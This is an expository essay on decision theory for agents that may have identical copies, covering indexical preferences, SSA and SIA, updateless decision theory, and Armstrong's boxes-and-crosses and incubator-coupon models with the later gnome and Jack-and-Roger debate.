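# Agents that value only what they make themselves: indexical and non-indexical preferences when copies may exist

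## Copies, self-locating uncertainty and preferences that use the word "my"

Most problems in decision theory concern how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world but knows who and where it is. In a smaller family of problems, the agent may have copies. A copy is another agent with the same decision procedure and the same evidence, so neither can tell which one it is. Even an agent that knows a great deal about the world may not know which of its inhabitants it is, or how many others are in its position. Philosophers call this uncertainty anthropic, self-locating or indexical.

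Copies complicate an ordinary kind of preference, such as valuing only the boxes one makes oneself. An agent with this preference must decide whether to make a box, and an identical agent may be facing the same decision in another room. Taken literally, the first agent's preference gives no value to the second agent's box. But because the two reason identically and will choose alike, one could instead treat the agent as valuing all boxes, whoever makes them, perhaps at a reduced value. Stuart Armstrong (2011) did this in *Three easy anthropic models and two hard ones*. He saw no obvious way to solve such a case directly, so he replaced the preference with an impersonal one that "seems equivalent". Whether it is equivalent depends on what the word "my" contributes to a preference, how an agent should reason about its own location, and what it may assume about its copies' choices.

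### Indexical and non-indexical preferences

An indexical is a word, such as "I", "my", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, or on where or when they say it. An indexical preference is one that its holder can state only with such a word, as in "I want boxes that I made". A non-indexical preference ranks complete descriptions of the world, and the ranking is the same whoever holds it.

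Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains the difference with two nationalists. Both believe in "my country right or wrong", but they live in different countries, so they want different things. If each replaced "my" with the name of his country, their beliefs would differ and the two men would no longer be identical. Two agents can therefore match in every internal respect and still have opposed preferences, if those preferences depend on a word like "my". Armstrong contrasts this with an agent devoted to a single cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips or awaiting the Messiah. Two copies of that agent agree about which worlds are better, while two selfish copies disagree because each wants the gain for herself.

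John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argued that replacing a word like "my" or "I" with a name or a description always loses something. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. Perry concluded that a belief state is distinct from what is believed. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which leads them all to check their carts, but each believes something about a different person. Some philosophers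 doubt that "I" raises any special problem, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, defended his claim again.

The problem is harder for an agent with copies than it was for Perry, who could have checked his name on his driving licence. An agent that cannot tell which copy it is has no name or description to put in place of "I". A preference for "boxes made in room 1" is about a room, and if the copy in room 2 acted on it, that copy would be trying to increase another copy's output instead of its own.

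David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the argument from belief to desire. He imagined two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, who know every truth about their world except that neither knows which god he is. Suppose both want to inhabit exactly this world, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than before, but not any further fact about the world. Lewis called attitudes of this kind *de se*, about oneself, and held that their objects are properties a person might have. *De dicto* attitudes have propositions as their objects, which Lewis took to be sets of possible worlds.

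His other example is closer to the boxes. An amnesiac named Lingens is lost in a library and wants to get out. Some possible worlds contain several people in exactly his situation, only some of whom escape. Lingens neither likes nor dislikes such a world as a whole, but he wants to be one of the people in it who escape. A world in which one copy makes a box and the other does not is similar, and we can't tell from a value assigned to the whole world which copy got what it wanted.

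Readers of Armstrong's 2011 post disagreed about whether the preference was well defined. One commenter did not see what "itself" could mean if two identical agents amount to one agent that controls the world from two places. Another replied with an example in which two hungry agents sit in separate rooms and each chooses a snack that it will then eat. The example does give "itself" a plain meaning. The first commenter answered that identical agents have identical decision problems, so no difference between their fates can affect either one's choice. Both points seem right. The agents' fates can differ, but neither agent's reasoning can respond to the difference, which is why the replacement looks promising.

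### The incubator and its coupon

The standard test case for self-locating uncertainty is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga introduced to the literature in 2000. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once, on Monday, if it lands heads, or twice, on Monday and Tuesday, if it lands tails. If they wake her twice, they give her a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. On waking, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

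A variant called the incubator suits the question of "my" boxes better. It comes from "Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption", a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one person or two, each alone in a dark room. Everybody knows the rules. In Bostrom's version, tails creates one person and heads creates two. Armstrong reverses this, so heads creates one person and tails creates two, in identical rooms. Nobody exists before the toss, so no earlier self can make a plan for the people to come, and the two people in the tails world have no shared past that might give either a reason to care about the other.

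Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by offering each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails and asking how much they should be willing to pay for it. He assumes that value is linear in money. If everyone created buys at price *x*, one person loses *x* in the heads world, and two people each gain 1 − *x* in the tails world. Although the coin is fair and nobody disputes these sums, the highest acceptable price depends on what the buyer cares about, because the second person's gain in the tails world may count fully, partly or not at all.

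### Two rules for locating oneself

Two rules dominate the literature on what a person in one of the rooms should believe about the coin. Both start from the prior world probability P(*w*), which is the probability of world *w* before anyone takes account of their own existence or position in it. We write *n*(*w*) for the number of copies in *w*.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the person keeps the prior world probabilities and treats themselves as a random observer within each world, so the chance of being a particular copy in *w* is P(*w*)/*n*(*w*). Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the person treats themselves as a random member of all the observers who might exist. Each possible position in *w* gets a weight of P(*w*), which is divided by the total weight to give a probability. A world's probability is then proportional to P(*w*) × *n*(*w*), so worlds with more copies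 become more probable relative to worlds with fewer.

| Where the person might be | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, the only person | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, in the first room | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, in the second room | 1/4 | 1/3 |

SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. Under SIA the three positions start with equal weights of 1/2, which sum to 3/2, so heads gets 1/3. People who answer 1/2 are called "halfers", and those who answer 1/3 are called "thirders". Older texts can be confusing because Bostrom used "SIA" only for the principle that one's existence favours worlds with many observers, and applied it on top of SSA. The definition above combines the two steps.

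Vincent Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, sets out the usual argument for each side. Halfers point out that Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 before the experiment and has learned nothing since, because she already knew she would wake at least once. Thirders appeal to long-run frequencies. If the incubator runs 1,000 times, it will create about 500 people after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of the people live in heads worlds. Armstrong replies that frequencies do not settle the matter, because half of the runs still come up heads and the idea of frequency does not determine whether to count people or runs.

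Each rule also has a well-known problem. SSA treats a person as a random draw from a population, called the reference class, and its answers can change with the choice of class. SIA leads to the "presumptuous philosopher", who knows that physics is indifferent between a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion, but bets on the larger at enormous odds before anyone has done the experiment. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) treats both problems as unresolved. It proposes conditioning both on the existence of a person with exactly one's own memories and on that person being the one "selected" from the population. The first condition favours populous worlds, and the second favours less populous ones.

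Others have tried to settle the dispute with betting arguments. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, finds that if Beauty follows an asymptotically optimal betting strategy, she is vulnerable to Dutch books spread over time if she is a halfer but not if she is a thirder. Armstrong objects that earlier arguments of this type rely on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others' winnings, which is the point in dispute for an agent that cares only about its own boxes.

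### Linked decisions

Even a settled credence would not determine the choice. Suppose the coin has landed tails and both people are deciding whether to buy the coupon. Two independent people could reach four outcomes, since each can buy or decline. If the two are copies, they will either both buy or both decline. If they decide by lot, both will choose the same odds. Armstrong calls such decisions linked, and defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach.

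Armstrong calls a linking self-confirming when believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. If two copies assume that they will decide alike, they reason from that assumption to the same act, so the assumption is self-confirming. The assumption that they will decide in opposite ways is false, because copies who share it still reason identically and do the same thing.

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent may take into account the link between its own choice and its copy's. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and buying a coupon in one room does not cause a purchase in the other. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the copy's choice, so it counts the second purchase too. Two people with the same preferences and the same credence in heads can therefore pay different prices for the coupon. They can also pay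 the same price despite having different credences, if a difference in their decision theories offsets the effect.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An agent can also calculate at either of two points. It can wait until it finds itself in a room, update its credences, and pick the act that then looks best. Or it can ask which policy, judged beforehand, would be best if every copy in its position followed it.

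The two procedures can give different answers even when nobody disputes the credences. Conitzer shows this with a game that has no coin toss. Beauty wakes three times, remembers nothing of the other wakings, and each time presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button at the other two wakings, and treats those presses as fixed. If they are both Left, pressing Right raises her payment from $200 to $300. If they are both Right, pressing Right raises it from nothing to $100. Right pays more in both cases, and the same reasoning applies at every waking, so she presses Right three times and collects $100. A policy of always pressing Left would have paid $200.

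Game theorists call the standpoint before a game *ex ante* and a player's standpoint during it *de se*, echoing Lewis. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of players who forget, argues that the ex ante standpoint suits AI systems and teams of agents better than the de se one. The ex ante standpoint also has a technical advantage, because a player who reasons de se needs beliefs even about positions that the chosen strategy never reaches, whereas choices at those positions make no difference to ex ante utility.

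Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the ex ante standpoint a general rule. An agent that follows UDT chooses a policy without first conditioning on its own observations. It picks the policy *d* that maximises the sum of P(*w*) × U(*w*, *d*) over all worlds, where P(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w* and U(*w*, *d*) is the value of *w* when all copies follow *d*. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Any part of the world that runs S on X will get the same Y, so the agent works out what would follow from each possible Y, wherever S runs, and chooses the one whose total consequences it likes best. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says that until you learn which copy you are, "You're all your copies at once."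 In the incubator, nobody exists before the toss, so "beforehand" refers to a standpoint for judging policies, not a moment in time.

The agent with the boxes can't state its preference directly in UDT, because the utility function in Dai's proposal applies to complete histories of the programs that might make up the world and can't refer to "the box that *I* made". Anyone who wants to use UDT with an indexical preference has to translate the preference first. One reader took Armstrong's 2011 post to be about the choices somebody would face in converting their present preferences into a form UDT can use.

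### What "equivalent" can mean

A translation of this kind can succeed in a weak sense and fail in a stronger one. It succeeds in the weak sense if the original preference and its replacement lead to the same choice in one problem. This is easy to achieve and shows little. Suppose each person in the incubator may buy the coupon for 10p, buy it for 60p, or buy nothing. A person who adds up everyone's winnings and a person who averages them will both buy at 10p. If the 10p offer is removed, only the first person will buy at 60p, because the expected total is a gain of 10p while the expected average is a loss of 10p.

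A stricter standard requires the two preferences to rank all common policies the same way, where a common policy is one that all the copies follow together. The preferences then also agree on any menu drawn from those policies, so an observer who used the replacement would predict every choice correctly. The two utility functions can still assign different numbers, since multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change its ranking. Armstrong notes that the constant does matter when an agent combines the preference with another one, because it affects how much of one the agent will give up for the other.

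By the strictest standard, two preferences are equivalent only if they rank all outcomes the same way, including outcomes that linked copies could never produce together. An indexical preference and a non-indexical one cannot meet this standard. If a world contains two copies and a single box, made in room 1, the copy in room 1 prefers that world to one with no boxes, while the copy in room 2 is indifferent. A non-indexical function gives each world one value, so it cannot match both copies' rankings.

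Linked copies never bring about that lopsided world by their own choices, so the replacement might still rank common policies correctly. Checking this requires an expected value for each policy under the indexical preferences too, and the agent cannot compute one until it has decided how much it values a world where only its copy exists.

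## The boxes-and-crosses problem and the halving trick

In his 2011 post, Armstrong compared only what agents get in the worlds where they exist, and did not ask that question. He used a problem small enough to work by hand. There are two equally likely worlds, W1, which contains one copy of the agent, and W2, which contains two. Each agent can act once, making either a box or a cross. A cross is worth 2 in both worlds, while a box is worth 5 in W1 and nothing in W2. The agent knows all this but cannot tell which world it is in.

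An agent that knew it was in W1 would make a box, and one that knew it was in W2 would make a cross. Without that knowledge, it has to choose one shape for both cases, and any copy of it will choose the same one. Choosing crosses loses 3 in W1, because the agent makes a cross worth 2 instead of a box worth 5. In W2, each of the two agents makes a cross worth 2 instead of a worthless box, but how much the second cross counts is open to argument. The gain is 4 if it counts in full, which outweighs the loss of 3, but only 2 if it adds nothing.

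### Three models without the word "my"

Armstrong called three of his five models easy. In these three, the agent's preference is non-indexical, meaning it cares which shapes exist, not who made them.

In the first model, values add up. The expected value is ½ × (2 + 2 + 2) = 3 if everyone makes crosses and ½ × (5 + 0 + 0) = 2.5 if everyone makes boxes, so the agent makes crosses.

In the second model, only the existence of a shape counts, and duplicates add nothing. Someone who wants a rare symphony to survive might value its manuscripts this way, since one is enough. Crosses now have an expected value of ½ × (2 + 2) = 2, and boxes still have 2.5, so the agent makes boxes.

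An agent with this second preference could do slightly better by randomizing, if it had the means. If each agent independently makes a cross with probability 1/4, the expected value rises to about 2.56. This is because the two agents in W2 have two chances of making the one cross that matters there, which slightly outweighs the boxes lost in W1. Randomizing doesn't help when values add up, because the expected value of a mixed policy then always lies between those of the two pure ones.

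The third model starts with worlds that may contain no agents. W1 has one "proto-agent" and W2 has two, and each has an independent 1/M chance of becoming an agent, where M is a million. An agent therefore exists with probability 1/M in W1 and almost 2/M in W2. Crosses have an expected value of about 3/M and boxes 2.5/M, so an agent that finds that it exists should make crosses.

This result does not require the values of duplicates to add up. Let *p* be the chance that a proto-agent becomes an agent, and suppose, as in the second model, that duplicates add nothing. The expected value is then 3*p* − *p*² for crosses and 2.5*p* for boxes, so crosses win whenever *p* is below 1/2. At *p* = 1, crosses are again worth 2 and boxes 2.5, so boxes win. When *p* is tiny, W2 rarely contains two agents, so there is rarely a duplicate to discount. The second proto-agent matters because it gives W2 another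 chance of containing an agent.

Armstrong thought this model seemed to support full non-indexical conditioning, a theory of self-locating belief that is close to SIA but distinct from it. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed that people should condition on the existence of someone with exactly their own memories and experiences, and on nothing that needs a word like "I" or "now". In the proto-agent model, such a person is almost twice as likely to exist in W2 as in W1. The probability of W2 therefore rises from 1/2 to about 2/3, which is also the SIA answer.

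Armstrong came to see a problem with the theory, which is that agents' credences can change in a direction they could have predicted. Suppose the agents certainly exist, are identical, and are each about to toss a coin twenty times. Both worlds are sure to contain someone with their present memories, so on Neal's rule they give W2 a probability of 1/2. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses has about a one in a million chance of occurring. Once an agent has seen its own sequence, someone with exactly its memories is almost twice as likely to exist in W2 as in the other world, so its probability for W2 rises to about 2/3, whatever the sequence was. The tosses have in effect turned the agents into Armstrong's proto-agents, although nobody has learned anything that bears on which world is real.

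### An agent that values only its own shape

The fourth model, the first that Armstrong called hard, introduces the indexical preference, so the agent now values only the shape it made itself. This causes no difficulty in W1, which has only one agent. In W2, each agent values its own cross at 2 and its copy's cross at 0, so the two disagree about what each cross is worth. In the fifth model, chance removes one of the two agents in W2 after they have decided.

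Armstrong replaced this preference in two steps. He first let the agent value every shape in its world, whoever made it, as in the additive model. This step alone would double the value an agent gets from crosses in W2, because it would count two crosses instead of one. So he then halved the value of every shape in W2, which makes a cross there worth 1 and leaves a box worth nothing.

| What the agent values | Crosses, W1 | Crosses, W2 | Boxes, W1 | Boxes, W2 |
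|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own shape only | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Every shape, at full value | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Every shape, at half value in W2 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 | 0 |

With the halved values, crosses have an expected value of ½ × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2 and boxes have 2.5, so the agent makes boxes.

Armstrong treats the two preferences as equivalent because the totals in the first and last rows match in every column. Every agent that exists gets as much utility under the replacement as under the original, whichever shape the agents make and whichever world is real.

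The two preferences no longer match if the two agents in W2 make different shapes. Under the original preference, the agent that made the cross gets 2 and the other gets nothing, while under the replacement both get 1. A footnote in Armstrong's later paper on anthropic decision theory helps explain why this may not matter. Armstrong observes that one kind of selfish agent behaves as if it were equally likely to be either of two other agents, one that values the total gain of both copies and one that wants its copy to lose whatever it gains itself.

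The same idea can be written as an identity. Let *a* be the value of the agent's own shape and *b* the value of its copy's shape. Then

*a* = ½(*a* + *b*) + ½(*a* − *b*).

The term ½(*a* + *b*) is Armstrong's replacement, which counts both shapes at half value. The term ½(*a* − *b*) measures how far the agent is ahead of its copy and contains all the conflict between them. Linked copies make the same shape, so *a* equals *b* and the conflict term is zero. If the copies choose at random, they use the same odds. One may then get a cross while the other gets a box, but neither is ahead on average, so the conflict term adds nothing to a policy's expected value. The halving trick therefore omits only a part of the preference that linked copies cannot act on.

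Armstrong later stated the underlying idea as a principle called "irrelevant inside details". It applies to two situations that have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each of those decisions. If all the agents know this, he holds, they should decide the same way in both situations. The principle allows agents to ignore outcomes that linked copies could never produce, including the outcome where only one copy makes a cross.

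A causal decision theorist can object that the principle tacitly assumes evidential decision theory. The objection has some force against the halving trick in particular. Suppose an agent in W2 treats its copy's choice as fixed. Under the original preference, making a cross instead of a box gains it 2. Under the replacement it gains only 1, because the other half of the benefit was supposed to come from the copy's cross. So for this agent, the replacement understates what is at stake in W2.

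Armstrong answers that even causal decision theorists would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle. Selfish agents could therefore see it as a deal that would benefit them all if everyone kept to it. This explains why an agent would want the deal to be in force. It is less clear that it gives an agent a reason to keep the deal when it is already in one of the rooms and believes it cannot affect the other agent's choice.

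### Dividing by the number of copies

Halving is what the trick amounts to when there are two copies. For the general case, let P(*w*) be the prior probability of world *w* and *n*(*w*) the number of copies in it, as before. Let *u*(*w*, *d*) be the value of what one copy makes in *w* when all the copies follow policy *d*. An agent that adds up everything at full value ranks policies by the sum, over all worlds, of

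P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) × *u*(*w*, *d*).

If it first divides the value of each copy's output by the number of copies in that world, *n*(*w*) cancels, and it ranks policies by the sum of

P(*w*) × *u*(*w*, *d*).

The replacement therefore averages the copies' output within each world, then takes the expected value of that average across worlds. Linked copies all make the same thing, so the average equals what each of them makes.

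Dividing can affect the agent's choices only when the agent is unsure how many copies there are. If every world has the same number, dividing shrinks every policy's score by the same factor. But if W2 contained a billion agents, the additive agent would overwhelmingly favor crosses, while the agent with divided values would still compare 2 with 2.5 and make a box. Armstrong connected this to the presumptuous philosopher's bets on the more populous universe. The own-shape model seems to imply that the philosopher would be wrong to take such bets, while the proto-agent model seems to imply that he would be right.

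The agent's choice also depends on the size of the discount. If each shape in W2 carries a fraction *k* of its full value, crosses have an expected value of ½ × (2 + 2*k* + 2*k*) = 1 + 2*k*. Boxes stay at 2.5, since they are worth nothing in W2 at any discount. The two values are equal at *k* = 3/4, so the agent makes crosses if *k* is higher and boxes if it is lower. Halving the value of shapes in W2 is more than enough to make the agent choose boxes, and a 30% discount would also be enough. An agent that cared mainly about its own shape, but also a good deal about its copy's, could choose either.

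The additive agent makes crosses if the probability of W2 is above 3/7, or about 43%, while the agent with halved values makes them only if it is above 3/5. The two agents therefore disagree only between 43% and 60%. Armstrong's numbers suit his purpose because even odds fall in that range, so whether the agent halves its values determines what it makes.

The same split appears with the incubator's coupon, which pays £1 on tails. Armstrong works out the highest price for an agent that adds up the copies' winnings and for one that averages them. At price *x*, the expected total is ½ × (2(1 − *x*) − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2, so the first agent buys at any price below two thirds of a pound. The expected average is ½ × ((1 − *x*) − *x*) = ½ − *x*, so the second buys at any price below 50p. Dividing by the number of copies changes the agent's highest price from the thirder's to the halfer's, although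 the only probability either calculation uses is the coin's prior.

It matters that the divisor is the number of copies, not the number of people. Armstrong adds the same number of bystanders to both worlds, whom the agent cares about but who aren't offered the coupon, and averages over everyone. Without bystanders, the highest acceptable price is 50p. As their number grows, the price rises towards two thirds of a pound, because the second copy barely changes the size of the population, and dividing by almost the same number in both worlds barely changes the ranking. He compares this with SSA's trouble with reference classes.

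The same thing happens in the boxes-and-crosses problem. With *m* bystanders in each world, choosing crosses gains 4/(2 + *m*) in W2 and loses 3/(1 + *m*) in W1. The gain and loss are equal when *m* is 2, and the averaging agent switches to crosses when *m* is 3 or more. An agent that cares only about the shape it makes itself has no reason to switch, because bystanders don't affect what it makes or how much it values that shape. So for that agent, only dividing by the number of copies can be right.

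### What "itself" refers to

A commenter on the post proposed a single formula to cover the first four models. It has the same form as the UDT rule, with prior probabilities throughout, but U(*w*, *d*) is the utility that each agent in *w* receives if all of them follow *d*.

When everyone in W2 makes crosses, U is 4 for an additive agent, because it values both crosses, and 2 for an agent that values only its own. The expected value of making crosses is then 3 for the additive agent and 2 for the other, compared with 2.5 for making boxes. These values match Armstrong's but don't require a separate halving step. Armstrong agreed that this was another way to do it.

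The commenter also tried the formula on a puzzle without copies. Ten people who all want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and a coin toss makes one of them a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine of them if it lands tails. If the deciders all say yes, the charity receives $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If they all say no, it receives $700 either way. Under the prior probabilities, yes is worth $550 on average and no is worth $700, so the group should agree beforehand to say no. But someone who learns that they are a decider now gives tails a probability of 90%, which makes yes worth $910. If every decider reasons this way, they all say yes, and the charity receives $150 less on average than if they had all said no. The formula avoids this loss because it always uses the prior probabilities.

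Someone asked how this differed from ordinary expected utility maximisation. The commenter answered that the formula could handle several agents with different utility functions. This works only if all the agents in a world receive the same amount of utility. If one agent in W2 makes a cross for itself and the other makes a box, "the utility received by each agent" is not a single number. So the formula depends on linked decisions as much as the halving trick does.

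The commenter who could not see what "itself" meant in Armstrong's fourth model thought there was a deeper fault. In the commenter's view, every decision belongs to one decision problem, seen from one agent's standpoint, and a formula for several agents at once does not describe such a problem.

The person who replied with the example of two hungry agents, each with its own snack, added that one could build the situation in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and that a formalism is poor if it cannot describe it. The critic was not persuaded, and claimed to understand the environment but not the decision problem. A description of the grid would specify who eats what, but not what an agent should aim for when its choice determines both snacks and it cannot tell which one it will eat.

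The two also disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The critic's opponent suggested that anyone who rejected the snack problem would have to reject this game too. The critic saw a difference, because a player in the prisoner's dilemma knows which player they are and which payoff is theirs. Armstrong's agents do not know this, which makes "itself" hard to use in a calculation.

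The critic then compared the copies' situation to a lottery. Someone buying a ticket can't know the result, so they decide by the value of the lottery as a whole. An identical copy similarly has to decide before it can know which copy's outcome is its own.

This argument supports Armstrong's replacement. Suppose W2 contains one cross and one box, and an agent there is equally likely to be the maker of either. The agent's expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, which is also the world's value when every shape counts at half value. If both agents make crosses, both methods give 2. An agent can therefore have a preference about "itself", in the plain sense of the snack example, and still value W2 at the halved sum. But the even chance of being either copy is an extra assumption, and it covers only the agent's position within W2, not how much weight the agent should give W2 relative to W1.

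Another commenter disputed the answer in the fourth model on roughly those grounds, arguing that crosses give a higher expected utility per agent even if each agent values only its own shape. In 1,000 runs, half in each world, there are 500 agents in W1 and 1,000 in W2. If everyone makes crosses, every agent gets 2. If everyone makes boxes, the agents in W1 get 5 each and those in W2 get nothing, for an average of about 1.67. The commenter concluded that the fourth model is the first one divided by the number of agents, and should have the same answer.

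That conclusion follows if one divides by the total number of agents across all the runs. Armstrong instead divided within each world, so his calculation gives the lone agent in W1 as much weight as the two agents in W2 combined. The phrase "only the shape I made" doesn't obviously favour either method.

Armstrong wrote that many solutions, including a version of SIA, would reproduce his answers and that the calculations were correct, but that the intuition behind this seemed "suspect" in the fourth model. He also admitted that he was still confused. If he halved the value of shapes in W1 as well as in W2, his calculation would favour crosses by 1.5 to 1.25. An agent that gives no value to worlds where only its copy exists has a reason to halve both.

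## What the agent values in worlds where it does not exist

W1 contains only one agent, and the problem doesn't specify which of W2's two agents, A or B, it is. Suppose each is equally likely. A then has to decide how much it values a W1 that contains only B. Armstrong's halving trick implicitly settles this by leaving every shape in W1 at full value, whoever makes it. A therefore values B's shape in W1 as if it were its own, even though it gives B's shape in W2 no value. If A gave B's shape no value in either world, W1 would lose half its weight and A would make crosses.

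This choice came to light in 2014, in a dispute about how much a selfish person should pay for the incubator's coupon.

### People who agree about outcomes

A person who adds up everyone's winnings will pay up to two thirds of a pound for the coupon, and one who averages them will pay up to 50p. Armstrong calls the first a total utilitarian and the second an average utilitarian.

According to Armstrong, two other kinds of people also pay up to two thirds of a pound. One is devoted to a cause and values money only as a means to it, so two winnings do twice as much good as one. The other is altruistic only towards her copies. She would rather have a chocolate bar herself than let Cinderella have it, but does not mind whether she or the second Sleeping Beauty gets it.

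Armstrong gives an example in which averaging is a sensible way to value winnings. Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate and eats it at once. Because of the amnesia drug, she will later remember only one of the two wakings. If she values only the memory of the pleasure, a second helping adds nothing.

All these people can evaluate the heads world without asking who is in it. Unlike two selfish copies, any two copies of such a person would agree on its value, so it doesn't matter which of them the machine created.

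Armstrong first thought that this disagreement did not affect the price. If everyone buys at price *x*, each selfish person who exists loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails. Average utilitarians get the same utilities from the same linked decisions, in the same worlds and with the same probabilities. An early version of his principle of irrelevant inside details implies that the two should decide alike, so selfish people should also pay up to 50p. The halving trick relies on the same reasoning.

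### The gnome in the cell

Beluga, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014) that selfish people should pay up to two thirds of a pound. Nobody exists before the incubator's coin toss, so the argument could not rely on what price the people the incubator creates would have committed to beforehand.

Beluga first imagined a benevolent creator who programs a maximum price into the people it makes. If they are all total utilitarians, the creator can adopt their goal and choose two thirds of a pound. If they are all average utilitarians, it chooses 50p. But a creator of selfish people can't adopt all their goals, because those goals conflict.

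So Beluga replaced the creator with gnomes. Each of the two cells contains a gnome before the toss, and a gnome that sees a human appear in its cell adopts that human's goal. The gnomes are alike enough that their advice is linked, and neither knows whether its cell is the one that will be used after heads. Each gnome therefore faces three possibilities:

- With probability 1/4 the coin lands heads and its cell stays empty.
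- With probability 1/4 the coin lands heads and a human appears in its cell.
- With probability 1/2 the coin lands tails and a human appears in its cell.

A gnome with an empty cell has nobody to care about. If it plans to advise a selfish human to buy at price *x*, its expected utility is

¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*.

This is positive at any price below two thirds of a pound. The gnome reaches the same price if it waits until it sees a human. A human is twice as likely to appear after tails as after heads, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of tails rises to 2/3. This is ordinary updating, because the gnome existed all along and could have seen an empty cell. Beluga saw no reason for the human to reject the gnome's advice.

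Beluga thinks the comparison with average utilitarians fails before the toss. At least one human will exist, so a gnome can already care about the average welfare of the humans who will exist, but it cannot yet care about the particular selfish human in its cell, who may never exist.

### Leaving out the worlds without me

A commenter on the post, lackofcheese, restated the argument with two operators. Let F be any utility function over worlds. The function IF equals F in worlds where I exist and zero where I do not. The function JF does the opposite, so it is zero where I exist and equals F where I do not. Every world falls on one side or the other, so

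F = IF + JF.

Let S be the selfish function, which counts only the money I own. I own nothing in worlds where I don't exist, so S is already zero there. Applying I therefore changes nothing, and IS = S. Let A be the average utilitarian's function, which still has a value in those worlds. Using the probabilities from the gnome's three cases, the expected value of buying under A divides into two parts:

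- IA contributes ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*.
- JA contributes ¼ × (−*x*) = −¼*x*.

The first part is what the selfish person expects. Armstrong's comparison of the two kinds of people was therefore correct for worlds where the copies exist, because linked copies get the same utility there under S and A. The whole difference in price comes from the second part, the loss that a lone stranger suffers after heads. An average utilitarian who ignored worlds where she does not exist would pay up to two thirds of a pound, as the selfish person does.

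The operators also reveal an ambiguity in the gnomes' goals. The gnome that lackofcheese calls submissive adopts the goal of any human in its cell and is otherwise indifferent, so it maximises IF. A pre-emptively submissive gnome with an empty cell adopts the goal a human there would have had, so it maximises F. The two gnomes give selfish humans the same advice, because IS = S. For total utilitarians, the pre-emptive gnome advises a price of 2/3 of a pound, while the submissive gnome advises 4/5 of a pound, because it ignores half of the losses after heads but counts both gains after tails. The higher price is right for a person who cares about the total only if she exists, but an ordinary total utilitarian who pays it has counted the second buyer wrongly.

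On this account, a human should take a gnome's advice if they have the same utility function over all the worlds that were possible at the start and the human knows nothing that the gnome does not. The selfish human meets both conditions with either gnome.

Armstrong tried having each gnome adopt the goal of the nearest human, even if that human is in the other cell. A gnome whose own cell stays empty after heads now counts the other human's loss, so its expected utility is ¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and it advises paying up to 50p. lackofcheese answered that the human in cell B should reject this advice, because it depends on a world the human does not care about.

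Armstrong also suspected that the gnomes distorted the problem, because their number stays fixed while the number of humans varies. He described an incubator that always creates two people but cancels any deal that the second person makes after heads. Average utilitarians then lose only *x*/2 on average after heads, so they pay up to two thirds of a pound instead of 50p. Beluga replied that adding a human changes the population over which people average, but adding a gnome does not.

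The reply is fair, but Armstrong's example shows where the selfish price comes from. The average in his example is ½ × (−*x*/2) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*, the same formula as before. A selfish person who ignores worlds without herself behaves as if she were averaging over both people who might exist and counting the missing one as zero. The ordinary average utilitarian averages only over the people who exist.

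### Jack and Roger

Armstrong accepted that the argument was sound and found that it did not need gnomes. He named the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger. After heads, the machine creates either Jack or Roger, with equal probability. Jack is indifferent to a world that contains only Roger, so he expects ½ − ¾*x* from buying and pays up to two thirds of a pound. Roger reasons the same way. Both men arrive at the same price because the odds are even, so neither has to know which name is his.

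But Armstrong noticed that this result depends partly on the names, which make it natural for Jack to say that a world with only Roger in it has nothing to do with him. In the original problem the two are strictly identical, and the names are only labels, like 1 and 2. A selfish person might then see no real difference between a heads world that contains him and one that contains an exact copy in his place. He would count a loss of *x* in both, expect ½ − *x* from buying, and pay up to 50p.

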